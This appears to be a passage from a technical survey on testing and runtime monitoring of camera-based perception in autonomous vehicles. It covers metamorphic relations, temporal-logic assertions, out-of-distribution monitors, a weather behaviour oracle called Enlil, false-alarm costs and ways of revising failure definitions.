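A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should respond to a known change in the input. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) inserted an extra object into each photograph and required the detector's results for everything else to stay the same. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to traffic lights. Rain doesn't move a traffic light or change its colour, so adding simulated rain to a photograph shouldn't change the lights the detector reports. If the tester recolours a red light green, the detector should report a green light in the same position.

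In the earlier example, a detector found 90 of 100 cyclists through a clean lens and 60 through a lens with a raindrop on it. Suppose the results for individual cyclists were as follows.

| | Found with raindrop | Missed with raindrop |
|---|---|---|
| Found on clean image | 58 | 32 |
| Missed on clean image | 2 | 8 |

A rule that the output must not change flags 34 cyclists. The raindrop made the detector miss 32 of them, but it made the detector find the other two, which it had missed without the raindrop. The rule doesn't flag the eight cyclists the detector missed both times, because the output didn't change. The rule also makes sense only for small changes to the image, since a detector should stop reporting a car once the simulated rain hides it completely.

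The tester also has to decide how similar two outputs must be to count as matching. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) warns that requiring exact equality produces many false alarms, because boxes drift slightly between versions of a scene. Lu and colleagues allow for drift by comparing mean average precision, which fell by 39.8% on their altered images. But they calculate it from labelled boxes, so their test still needs labels for the original photographs. *SETA* (2026) uses relations in simulated fog and snow to test a railway vision system for which no correct answers are available.

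A car in real fog has no clean image for comparison, but its computer can alter the current image slightly and run the network again. In *MarMot*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) tried this on a small rover that steers itself around an indoor track marked with coloured tape. One of their five relations uses a mirror image. If the network steers 0.30 to the right on the original, it should steer 0.30 to the left on the mirrored one. If it steers only 0.10 to the left, the score for that frame is the difference, 0.20. The monitor combines the scores of the last ten frames and raises an alarm when the result is more than 10% above the highest value from a set of normal laps.

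They compared this monitor with others on two tracks, using image effects such as fog, blur and noise. Some effects were strong enough to make the rover leave the track, while milder versions were harmless. They also used recordings of a simulated car leaving the road in rain, fog, snow and changing daylight. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm.

| Monitor | Harmful effects, tracks 1 and 2 | Harmless effects, tracks 1 and 2 | Simulated car leaving the road |
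|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror relation | 35%, 65% | 50%, 8% | 54% |
| Disagreement among ten networks | 31%, 37% | 0%, 0% | 26% |
| Unfamiliar images, convolutional version | 17%, 27% | 8%, 6% | 18% |
| Unfamiliar images, variational version | 9%, 10% | 0%, 0% | 100% |

On track 1, the mirror relation raised alarms for harmless effects more often than for harmful ones. This may be partly because the rover left the track about seven seconds after a harmful effect began, leaving less time for an alarm. But the underlying scores were also poor, as a harmful recording had a 40% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing. Ayerdi and colleagues conclude that, with the right thresholds, their approach is the best at separating harmful from harmless anomalies. For image effects, however, the best relation for this was added noise on track 1 and mirroring on track 2,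 and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

The last row shows the risk of relying on one test system. The variational monitor missed nine in ten of the rover's failures but caught every failure of the simulated car. It also raised false alarms in 17% of the car's normal recordings.

### Rules over time

Kang and colleagues noticed that detectors trained on still photographs often miss a car for one frame of a video. Objects on a road don't vanish for a tenth of a second and then return, so the researchers wrote a short program to flag such gaps. They call this kind of program a model assertion. It can use any of the network's inputs and outputs, and it returns either a yes-or-no answer or a score for how serious the problem seems.

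Temporal logic can express the same rule precisely. Let p mean "the detector reports this cyclist". The rule is

G((p ∧ XXp) → Xp)

where G means "always", X means "in the next frame", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". In words, if the detector reports the cyclist now and two frames from now, it must also report him in the frame between. The monitor needs the third frame to check the second, so at ten frames a second the alarm comes at least a tenth of a second after the miss. It also needs a tracking program to decide that the boxes show the same cyclist.

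The flicker rule can raise more alarms for the less dangerous of two raindrops. In the earlier example, one drop hid a cyclist in every other frame for ten seconds, and another hid him for five seconds without a break. The rule raises 49 alarms for the first drop and none for the second.

A further rule can cover the second drop:

G((p ∧ ¬e) → (Xp ∨ XXp ∨ XXXp))

In this rule, e means "the box touches the edge of the image", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". A cyclist who was not about to leave the image must appear again within three frames. The rule will also raise an alarm when he rides behind a lorry, unless the developer adds an exception for hidden objects. Waiting longer would reduce false alarms, but the car in the earlier braking example could safely miss only four frames. If the raindrop covers the cyclist from the moment he comes into view, p is never true and the network breaks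 neither rule.

Simulation can avoid this weakness because the simulator records where every cyclist is. Tran and colleagues (2025), cited in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026), used linear temporal logic to check autonomous driving in simulation. A developer could test the car in simulated fog against a rule about the cyclists actually present, and use the weaker rule about reported cyclists when the car is on real roads.

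In four applications, including driving and video analysis, 88% to 100% of the cases that Kang and colleagues' assertions flagged were real errors. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. These percentages don't measure the share of all errors that the assertions found.

A monitor can also combine weak evidence from many frames. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) does this for programs that follow an object through a video. In a simple test of this kind, the monitor starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it in each frame by how much more likely the observed signal is under failure than under normal tracking. If the developer wants at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the monitor raises the alarm only when the value reaches 100. If the signal in each frame is twice as likely under failure, that takes seven frames, since 2⁷ = 128.

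The study reports few false alarms and short delays with two families of trackers on four video collections. The version without labels uses signals from inside the tracker, so it can miss a failure that leaves those signals looking normal. The 1% guarantee requires an accurate description of normal signals, and a description based on clear weather may not hold in harmless fog.

### Disagreement and low confidence

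Kang and colleagues also give an assertion for a car with a camera and lidar. It projects the three-dimensional lidar boxes onto the camera image and counts those that don't overlap any camera box. A mismatch means that at least one set of boxes is wrong, but doesn't show which. Because the assertion counts only lidar boxes, it leaves out a cyclist detected by the camera but missed by lidar. A developer would need to compare the boxes in both directions to catch this, and even then would miss a pedestrian whom fog hides from both sensors.

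Disagreement between networks works similarly. In the comparison by Ayerdi and colleagues, ten networks had the same design but different starting weights and training samples, and the monitor calculated the standard deviation of their answers. If ten detectors were monitored this way, and five gave a cyclist a confidence score of 0.9 while five gave 0.1, the standard deviation would be 0.4, a strong sign of trouble. If a raindrop covered the cyclist and all ten gave 0.02, the standard deviation would be zero and the monitor would miss the failure. Physical changes to the track, such as a covered line or an obstacle, exposed this weakness, and the ten-network monitor raised an alarm in only one of nine harmful recordings on each track.

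Checking a single network's confidence takes less computation, but a missed object often has no box and therefore no score. Zimmermann and colleagues call these cases silent failures, because the detector can return an empty list without any warning. Boxes with high scores can also be wrong. Kang and colleagues used assertions to find errors among the 10% of outputs with the highest confidence, and a monitor looking for low confidence would have missed those errors.

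*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* tests lower thresholds for bad weather, which come with a statistical limit on the expected share of missed objects. Setting the thresholds requires labelled images of each kind of weather, but they can then be used on the road without labels.

### Tests on intermediate outputs

A perception system often produces intermediate results before its final answer, and these can show what has gone wrong. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated spacecraft that uses a camera to estimate its position relative to an asteroid. The software finds recognisable points on the surface, then calculates the position from them. Six reliability tests measure, for example, how many points the software finds, how many stay still between frames, and how sharp the image is.

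The system considers three possible faults: a rapidly moving scene, a damaged camera and a view with too little detail. For each, it predicts what the tests would show if that fault were present, which is the counterfactual part of the method. It then compares these predictions with the actual results. Suppose all three faults start out equally likely, and the observed results have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under them. The first fault is then 60% likely. If the next results have the same probabilities, its share rises to

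0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.36 ÷ 0.46 = 78%

An active version turns the spacecraft to make the faults easier to tell apart. It scores a manoeuvre u for a suspected fault i as

value(u, i) = D(P_i, P_0) + Σ D(P_i, P_j)

where P_i is the distribution of test results expected under fault i, P_0 is the distribution without a fault, and the sum covers the other faults j. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again. The system gives more weight to the likelier faults and subtracts a penalty for straying too far from the planned path.

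All the methods Han and colleagues compared identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the active version correctly diagnosed mild ones. The same fault produced different test results from different viewpoints, so a fixed limit, such as a minimum number of points, can cause false alarms. A car's camera can have the same problem, because it finds few points on a blank wall even on a clear day.

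The method assumes only one fault is present at a time and that somebody has listed it. A car in fog with a raindrop on the lens breaks the first assumption, and a smear of an unknown substance may break the second. In both cases the probabilities still add up to 100%, so the diagnosis can look certain and be wrong. A car can't turn freely to get a better view, but it could run its wipers and check whether the test results change. That would help distinguish a raindrop from fog, but it wouldn't show whether the detector had missed a cyclist.

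### Why an unfamiliar image is not a wrong answer

Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning images unlike those in the training set. A detector can still be right about such an image, and it can also make mistakes on familiar ones. This limits these monitors even where they seem well suited, as when a detector trained only in clear weather encounters fog.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge monitors by whether they reject a network's wrong answers. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes, even though any given image is equally unfamiliar to both.

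They also argue that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. One of their classifiers was right on 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. As they increased the brightness in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step, the classifier was noticeably worse but still right on most pictures.

Suppose a tester nevertheless treats that first step as unfamiliar and builds a monitor that recognises such pictures perfectly. The results for 1,000 pictures of each kind would be as follows.

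| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, all accepted | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened pictures, all rejected | 804 | 196 |

The monitor catches 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, but also discards 804 correct answers. If there were ten ordinary images for every brightened one, it would catch only 196 of 826 errors, or 24%. The share of errors a monitor catches therefore depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images in the test, and most of a car's images may be ordinary.

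Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on 54 scenarios, pairing each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs. The sets contained new categories of object, altered images, or images with small changes designed to mislead the network. Even with new categories, where every answer on an unfamiliar image is wrong by definition, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and it missed more in the other two groups. Six real monitors also ranked differently when tested on recognising unfamiliar images than when tested on catching errors, so a developer who relied on the first test, which is the usual one, could choose a monitor that is worse at catching errors.

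They suggest fitting a monitor only to the training images that the network gets right, which needs no new data. Developers usually fit it to all the training images, including a few that the network gets wrong. Leaving those out raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

Zimmermann and colleagues found an even larger gap for object detectors. They tested whether monitors could identify photographs in which a detector had missed at least one person. On ordinary photographs, three methods based on unfamiliarity gave an image with a missed person a higher alarm score than an image with nobody missed only 52.5% to 54.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Their own monitor scored 92.9%. It was trained on examples labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone, and it compares the detector's internal features with those of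 DINO, a general-purpose vision network.

Part of this advantage comes from the training labels, which the other three methods didn't have. The labels don't explain all of it, because a simpler monitor that used the same labels and only DINO's features did much worse. The monitor helped less in bad weather. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms on ordinary photographs, it accepted rain, snow and fog images in which the detector found 71.4% of people, compared with 66.1% in all such images. The paper's conclusion gives 85% recall for both ordinary and unusual images, but its results show an average of 34.2% over six unusual groups, which include sketches and tattoos.

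The most direct evidence about fog comes from an aircraft landing system. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, tested monitors for a network that finds runways. One monitor rejects any image whose brightness, saturation, amount of detail or number of edges falls outside the usual range for the training images. Another examines values inside the network and rejects those outside the range seen in correct detections. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

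| Simulated fog | Images the detector got wrong | Unfamiliar-image monitor: wrong and correct outputs rejected | Internal monitor: wrong and correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24% | 37% and 41% | 21% and 10% |
| Medium | 26% | 76% and 79% | 22% and 12% |
| Heavy | 29% | 96% and 94% | 27% and 13% |

At every level of fog, the unfamiliar-image monitor rejected correct outputs about as often as wrong ones. It detected fog but gave almost no information about which foggy images had caused an error. The internal monitor was twice as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one, but it missed about three-quarters of the errors.

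Dario and colleagues still see a use for both monitors, together with a third that checks whether the aircraft is within its approved approach path. On ordinary test images, each monitor alone caught about a fifth of the errors. All three together caught 48%, but also rejected 39% of the correct outputs. Checking for unfamiliar images is a defensible precaution when a developer has no evidence of how the network performs in fog and another system can take over. Once the developer has tested the network in fog, rejecting all fog images makes no use of the test results.

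### How Enlil's behaviour oracle works

Enlil keeps the recall-based definition of failure but does all the labelling in advance. On the road, its behaviour oracle needs only the camera image, which it processes in four steps:

1. The first part separates suspected interference, such as a raindrop, from the rest of the scene.
2. The second reduces that interference to a set of features.
3. The third estimates the context from the features. For a raindrop, this means its position, radius and blur.
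4. The last predicts the behaviour category from the estimated context.

The oracle returns both a description of the condition and a prediction, such as "expected pedestrian misdetection". An engineer investigating an alarm can check the description. For example, if the estimate of the drop's radius is wildly wrong, the prediction based on it is probably a mistake.

Enlil first trains the last part of the network alone to predict the category for each context in its archive. It then freezes that part and trains the whole network to estimate the context from altered images. Because the last part is frozen, the rest of the network learns features that describe the weather instead of shortcuts to the category.

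This design limits what the oracle can predict. Since the categories depend on recall over a whole set of images, an oracle that estimates the drop correctly gives the same category whether the drop covers a cyclist or an empty patch of sky. It predicts the detector's average performance under that drop, but the detector may still find everyone in the current image or miss the only person in it. The monitor from Zimmermann and colleagues makes a separate prediction for each image, so a developer could train such a monitor on images altered with Enlil's contexts.

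### How accurate the oracle is

The Enlil experiments used separate oracles for fog, lens flare, raindrops and falling rain. The table shows the percentage of each category that the oracles classified correctly after training on 1,200 contexts, chosen either by Enlil's balanced search or by random sampling. The "objects" category means that overall recall had fallen too far, and "pedestrians" means that only pedestrian recall had.

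| Condition | Enlil: objects | Enlil: pedestrians | Enlil: harmless | Random: objects | Random: pedestrians | Random: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI fog | 98.5 | 90.1 | 76.4 | 96.9 | 0.0 | 93.2 |
| KITTI lens flare | 85.0 | 75.3 | 84.5 | 75.0 | 40.2 | 94.8 |
| KITTI raindrop | 89.3 | 79.2 | 88.3 | 93.2 | 60.1 | 79.7 |
| KITTI rainfall | 89.7 | 73.3 | 27.3 | 96.6 | 4.7 | 71.5 |
| Waymo fog | 97.8 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 88.2 | 53.3 |
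| Waymo lens flare | 80.4 | 40.3 | 80.3 | 51.2 | 3.8 | 99.2 |
| Waymo raindrop | 77.0 | 52.8 | 88.4 | 56.1 | 37.1 | 96.7 |
| Waymo rainfall | 82.1 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 97.7 | 12.7 | 37.9 |

The largest difference is for pedestrians in KITTI fog. The oracle trained on random contexts never recognised this category, probably because it had seen so few examples. At the published ratio, only about 46 of its 1,200 contexts were in this category, compared with 400 in Enlil's archive. The number of examples mattered even with balanced training, as Enlil's oracle recognised only 34.2% of these cases when its archive held 300 contexts.

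On KITTI, increasing the number of contexts from 300 to 1,200 raised accuracy on harmless rainfall only from 26.5% to 27.3%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three categories. This may be because only very light rain was harmless, so a small error in the estimated context could change the category. The oracle trained on random contexts recognised 71.5% of harmless rainfall but only 4.7% of cases in which the detector lost pedestrians. Enlil's oracle has the higher average accuracy, 63.4% against 57.6%, but this average gives each category equal weight, so it isn't enough to determine which oracle is better for a particular vehicle.

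These percentages don't show which wrong category the oracle predicted. If it mistakes a loss of pedestrians for a general loss of objects, the car still gets an alarm, but if it predicts "harmless", the car gets none. The tests also used simulated weather. The only published check on real drops used two Waymo photographs. The oracle correctly predicted possible trouble in both, which is encouraging, but two photographs are too few to establish an error rate.

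### What false alarms cost

If a car slows down whenever its oracle predicts trouble, false alarms lengthen the journey. Suppose it slows from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. A ten-kilometre journey takes 12 minutes at the higher speed and 20 at the lower one. In harmless rain, an oracle that performed as in the KITTI rainfall results would raise a false alarm for about 73% of the route, and the journey would take almost 18 minutes. If the oracle alerts a driver instead, the driver may learn from frequent false alarms to ignore the real ones. Zimmermann and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and consider it a key challenge for such monitors.

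Even an accurate oracle can produce mostly false alarms if harmful conditions are rare. The KITTI raindrop oracle recognised 88.3% of harmless drops and 89.3% of those that lowered overall recall too far. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 drops on a real lens are harmful. The oracle would raise an alarm for about 45 of them, but also for about 111 of the 950 harmless drops, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. Images without any drop could add more false alarms, but the published accuracies cover only altered images, so they don't show how often the oracle would raise an alarm on a clear day.

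A developer can trade missed failures against false alarms by changing the probability at which the oracle raises an alarm. Under the earlier rule for confidence thresholds, someone who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one missed failure should act on any probability of failure of at least 10%. But Enlil's balanced training distorts these probabilities. Two-thirds of the contexts in its archive are harmful, so the odds of harm in training are 2 to 1. If only 5% of real drops are harmful, the true odds are 1 to 19.

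Suppose the oracle gives a drop an 80% probability of causing failure, which is odds of 4 to 1. The corrected odds are

4 ÷ 2 × (1 ÷ 19) = 0.105

which is a probability of about 9.5%, just below the developer's limit. Used uncorrected, the same prediction would trigger an alarm with plenty of margin. The correction assumes that the oracle's probabilities were accurate for the balanced archive and that real drops within each category resemble the archived ones. It also requires an estimate of how often harmful drops occur, which the developer can get only by observing real lenses in real rain.

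## Testing and revising the definition

Enlil's behaviour oracle learns its categories from a failure definition. If the definition is wrong, even an accurate oracle will misjudge behaviour on the road. It will accept dangerous behaviour if the definition is too loose, and reject behaviour the car can cope with if the definition is too strict.

A tester has to look at the cases that passed to find out whether a definition is too loose. Many simulated driving tests fail a car only if it leaves its lane. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) shows a car that passed such a test while driving through a red light. The failed cases can show that a definition is too strict. If the car stops comfortably in nearly every foggy context classed as a failure, the definition is rejecting harmless behaviour.

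Both effects appear in *AutoAgent0* (2026), which varied the score below which a program rejects a car's planned manoeuvres. The table covers 34 simulated routes, with collisions calculated from the published rates.

| Threshold | Collisions | Routes not finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (loosest) | 6 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 |

The loosest threshold allowed six collisions, while the strictest in the table left eight routes unfinished. The developers chose 0.43, but the neighbouring thresholds gave four and five collisions. Differences that small could be due to chance, so the experiment supports a moderate threshold more than 0.43 specifically.

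### Moving the limits

The easiest check is to recalculate the verdicts with other limits, because it needs no new runs. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) did this in *When and How Severely* for Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a car's path from camera images. They added four strengths of random noise to the images and allowed the average error in the path to rise by up to 15%. When they changed the limit to 10% or 20%, the noise permitted in each type of driving scene changed by at most one step.

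One step is a large change on a scale of four, and a finer check would have shown that a smaller change could reverse the verdict. Over the 1,558 clips sorted by type, the average error under the strongest noise was 2.214 metres, against a limit of 2.209. The model therefore failed by five millimetres, and it would have passed if the limit had been raised to 16%.

A tester can report how far each limit could move before the verdict changes. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a report on a decision-making model, does this and recommends treating the closest cases as unsettled. In the earlier fog example with 200 pedestrians, recall fell by three points, with a 95% range of −0.1 to 6.1. If passing requires evidence that the drop is within the limit, the detector passes only with a limit of at least 6.1 points. The result is inconclusive for any limit between zero and 6.1 points, including one and five.

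The limit can also determine which models appear to fail. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), a looser threshold, below 0.7, left failures only in two smaller models. A reader who saw only that result would conclude that the other models had no failures.

The tester should vary the definition's wording as well as its numbers. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving rules as formulas and used most of them to choose the better of two drives. One rule required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When they required this only of the car's centre, the choice changed in 69 comparisons. Another rewording, about which vehicles count as being in front, changed only 23 choices but changed the deciding rule in 251 comparisons. An engineer who uses the deciding rule to decide what to repair would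 then work on a different problem, even where the choice stayed the same. For a pedestrian detector in fog, the wording to vary includes how closely a box must overlap the pedestrian and how small a pedestrian must be for the tester to exclude them.

Changing the limit doesn't expose a weakness in the metric itself. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that, judged by average error, the model tolerated the strongest noise in scenes with stop signals. But when an alteration changed the model's explanation of its plan, very large deviations occurred in 11.8% of cases at stop signals, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping.

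### Planting known faults

A tester can check whether a rule catches a particular kind of error by adding that error to the detector's output. Programmers do something similar in mutation testing, where they deliberately introduce faults into a program to see whether their tests detect them. The table applies this method to the earlier test set, in which the detector found 846 of 900 vehicles and 70 of 100 pedestrians. It treats the limits as percentage points.

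| Planted change | MoDALAS's rule | Enlil's rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little impact | Successful detection |
| Delete 5 detected pedestrians | Little impact | Pedestrian misdetection |
| Delete 60 detected vehicles | Degraded | Object misdetection |
| Add 500 pedestrians who do not exist | Little impact | Successful detection |
| Shift every pedestrian's box slightly towards the kerb | Little impact | Successful detection |

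Both rules miss the last two faults, and adjusting their limits would not help, so the tester has to add metrics for false alarms and position. The first row is a control, because a rule that reports failure when nothing has changed is also faulty.

The correct answers must come from a source other than the detector being tested. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) discusses software tests whose expected result comes from the code under test, so a fault changes both the expected and the actual result. The same problem occurs if a tester uses the detector's output on clean images as ground truth.

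Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposes planting faults in the messages from the perception software to the planner, for example by hiding an obstacle for one second. In the earlier braking example, the car stops a metre short of the pedestrian if the tester hides her for four frames, but hits her if the tester hides her for five. A definition based on collisions should therefore classify only the five-frame run as a failure, while one that requires a two-metre margin should classify both runs as failures. Shin reports no experiments and warns that simulators can give different results on identical runs, so each fault needs several runs.

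*MoDitector* (2025) reruns a failed drive and replaces the detector's output with the correct bounding boxes from the first perception error onwards. If the car no longer breaks the rule, the perception error probably caused the failure.

The program that calculates the verdict can also contain faults. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, planted seven kinds of defect in the scoring code for a test of AI agents that handle customers' requests. Eight checks caught 54 of the 57 planted defects that changed the code's behaviour. The checks missed the same defect in three settings because the scoring code hid its own error, so the relevant check recorded "not applicable".

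Chen also found that the scoring function left the correct solution in the database, where Chen's own test program later graded it as the agent's work. Correcting this lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and moved the top-ranked agent to third place. An agent that did nothing except say goodbye passed the database check, so a very simple test is enough to expose the mistake. The equivalent test for a detector takes minutes. The tester gives the scoring program an empty list of detections, which must produce a recall of 0, and then the labels themselves, which must produce a recall of 1.

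### Asking people about cases near the limit

People can check whether a rule classifies results sensibly, provided they don't see its classifications first. For *PlanContext* (2026), three reviewers judged 11,500 randomly chosen results from a driving test without seeing the automatic scores. Their consensus differed from the scores in about 0.7% of cases, or roughly 80. Most randomly chosen cases probably lie far from any limit, so the low disagreement rate is better evidence that the scoring program works than that the limits are right.

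Reviewing only the recorded failures can't reveal dangerous behaviour that the test missed. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a manual audit of the 169 simulated drives, out of 1,000, that an automatic tool had flagged. The auditors disagreed with the recorded type of failure in 13 cases and marked 19 as uncertain. The audit didn't cover the 831 drives that the tool had passed.

For fog, the tester could show people 40 short clips, half from contexts that narrowly passed and half from contexts that narrowly failed. The invented results below would lead to different revisions.

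| Passing clips judged acceptable | Failing clips judged acceptable | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Limit too loose |
| 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 | Limit too strict |
| 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | Metric does not capture what people object to |

Moving the limit would not help in the last case, because the rule separates the clips no better than chance.

The tester should show every clip the same way. Birchler and colleagues had 50 people rate the safety of simulated drives on a screen and in virtual reality. On average, people rated drives that passed the lane rule as safer, which supports the rule. But they felt significantly safer when they could control the car's speed, so their ratings depended partly on the set-up.

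Perfect agreement with human preferences is unrealistic. The rules that Chang and colleagues wrote matched the majority preference in about 81% of comparisons, while the typical annotator matched it in about 84%. Some disagreements are still informative. In one scene, pedestrians came close to the car, and the rules ranked a lane change higher because it kept more distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

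### Repeating contexts in real fog and water

Results in simulated fog poorly predict results in real fog, as *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* and other work showed, so the tester should repeat some contexts physically. These should include contexts the system passed in simulation, because repeating only the failures would not reveal any that the simulator missed. *SimFusion* (2026) compared two simulators, one more detailed than the other, and their results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. When they differed, the less detailed simulator had usually missed a failure.

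Cerema, a French public agency, runs a fog and rain chamber in Clermont-Ferrand. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes the chamber as 30 metres long and reports tests there with pedestrian mannequins. Instruments measure visibility continuously. In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), visibility rose from about 10 metres to more than 300 in roughly ten minutes as the fog dispersed, so one session can cover many fog densities.

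The chamber is too short for a pedestrian 40 metres away, but denser fog can partly make up for this. Under the formula used earlier, a person's contrast depends on the fog's density multiplied by the distance. Someone 40 metres away in fog with 100 metres of visibility keeps 30% of their contrast, as does someone 20 metres away in fog with 50 metres of visibility. But the nearer person looks twice as tall in the image, so a pass in the chamber is weaker evidence than a failure.

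Physical tests also vary from run to run. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* points out that repeatability must be measured for certification tests, which isn't necessary for a pure simulation. If recall in the chamber varies by four points between identical runs, a single run can't show whether the network meets a two-point limit.

To test the effect of a raindrop, the tester needs a dry image of the same moment. *Rainy screens* describes a two-part chamber that keeps one lens of a stereo camera dry while water hits the other. However, sprayed water differs from rain, and *LLPR* (2026) notes that earlier researchers sprayed flat glass a few centimetres from the camera, a setup unlike a curved windscreen. The test images in *LLPR* show natural drops.

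### Requirements revised after missed children

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) used failures to revise the requirements for a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. The original requirement, that the car must always detect a pedestrian, assumed that the pedestrian was visible. The team varied the scenes and recorded whether the car braked.

| What varied | Runs | Result |
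|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, clothing, direction and place | 25 | Unreliable detection of adults and children |
| Adult or child | Not stated | Children consistently missed, adults detected fairly reliably |
| Distance and crossing direction | 15 for each combination and type of pedestrian | Failures at short distance, including with an adult |
| Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 for adults, 15 for children | Late braking for at least one brightly dressed adult, children still unreliable |
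| Fog at 50% of the simulator's scale | 5 for adults, 5 for children | Every child missed, some adults detected late |

The researchers counted a failure against the requirement only if the scene was within the conditions the car should handle. They included 50% fog in those conditions and treated extreme fog as a sign that the conditions needed a clearer boundary. They made these decisions without involving drivers, regulators or other stakeholders.

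The team then tried several repairs. A larger detector was more accurate but took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62, and the team blamed this delay for continued failures at short distance. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so another cause seems likely. Retraining on 1,000 examples of children cut collisions from 100% to 0% in clear-weather scenes that had previously failed, and raised successful braking in fog from 0% to 100%. Retraining on only 50 failure examples had little effect. Separately, the team made the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%, which reduced collisions with children from 100% to 8%, or two in 25 runs.

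The revised requirements state the limits of visibility, set numerical limits for delay and confidence, and specify different degrees of braking depending on the detector's certainty. A tester can now check the assumption about visibility, which was previously unstated.

The results are less conclusive than the percentages make them appear. If the fog retest again used five runs with a child, five successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. The retraining images came from the same simulator as the tests, so the detector may have learned to recognise children as that simulator renders them. The published results for gentle braking leave out unnecessary braking, one of the first version's two main faults. Bennaceur and colleagues say the study wasn't designed to show that their process is better than another.

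### Grouping errors to find an unnamed failure

Bennaceur and colleagues grouped the failures they found by hand into problems of size, contrast and fog. They had deliberately varied all three, so these groups were easy to recognise. A program can also group errors without being given the categories in advance.

Aghababaeyan (2024), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability*, a University of Ottawa thesis, developed a method for image classifiers:

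1. Collect the images that the classifier gets wrong.
2. Use another network, VGG16, to describe each image with 512 numbers, and add the correct category and the classifier's answer.
3. Compress these 514 numbers into a few, keeping similar images close together.
4. Find dense clusters of images and set aside those that fit none.

A ResNet20 classifier made 3,575 errors on CIFAR-10, and these errors formed 177 clusters. The thesis counts each cluster as one fault, on the assumption that the classifier got the images in it wrong for the same reason.

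To test this assumption, Aghababaeyan retrained the classifier on its original training images plus 85% of the images in one cluster. If the cluster had a common cause, the classifier should also improve on the remaining 15%. Across the ten largest clusters, the retrained classifier got 69% of these remaining images right, compared with 29.8% of the images in other clusters. For a second classifier, the figures were 66.6% and 27.7%. The original classifiers had got all of these images wrong, so any retraining might have brought some improvement, but the gap of about 39 points is good evidence that the clusters are meaningful. It doesn't prove that each cluster has a single cause, because the correct category helped to form the clusters and retraining may partly have taught the classifier to favour that category.

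A tester could adapt this method to fog by cropping out the labelled box around each missed pedestrian and adding the pedestrian's distance to the description. Suppose the detector misses 200 of 1,000 pedestrians, and one cluster of these misses shows people pushing bicycles. The tester then counts everyone in the test set who is pushing a bicycle, including those the detector found.

| | Total | Missed | Recall |
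|---|---|---|---|
| People pushing bicycles | 50 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Other pedestrians | 950 | 160 | 0.83 |
| All pedestrians | 1,000 | 200 | 0.80 |

The detector just meets an overall limit of 0.80 while missing four in five people pushing bicycles. The tester can add recall for this group to the definition, but should confirm the weakness on new images, because a program that searches for clusters will find some that occur by chance.

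For whole drives, *Dynasto* (2026) groups collisions by the relative positions and speeds of the vehicles just before impact. This grouping could separate late braking from swerving even if fog caused both.

### Revising a rule or moving the limit to pass

Testers who learn from results have to revise the definition of failure after seeing them, but a developer can also revise it just to get a pass. Suppose a detector's recall in fog with 100 metres of visibility is 0.78 and the required minimum is 0.80. The developer could improve the detector, lower the minimum to 0.75, or restrict the car to fog with at least 150 metres of visibility. The last two options turn the failure into a pass without changing the detector.

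Lowering the required score or restricting the car to thinner fog could still be justified. If the car's top speed in fog has dropped from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour, a new calculation of stopping distances may support a required score below 0.80. That reason would apply whatever the detector had scored, unlike the argument that it nearly reached 0.80. Restricting the car to thinner fog is also reasonable if the car can measure visibility and respond safely when it falls too low.

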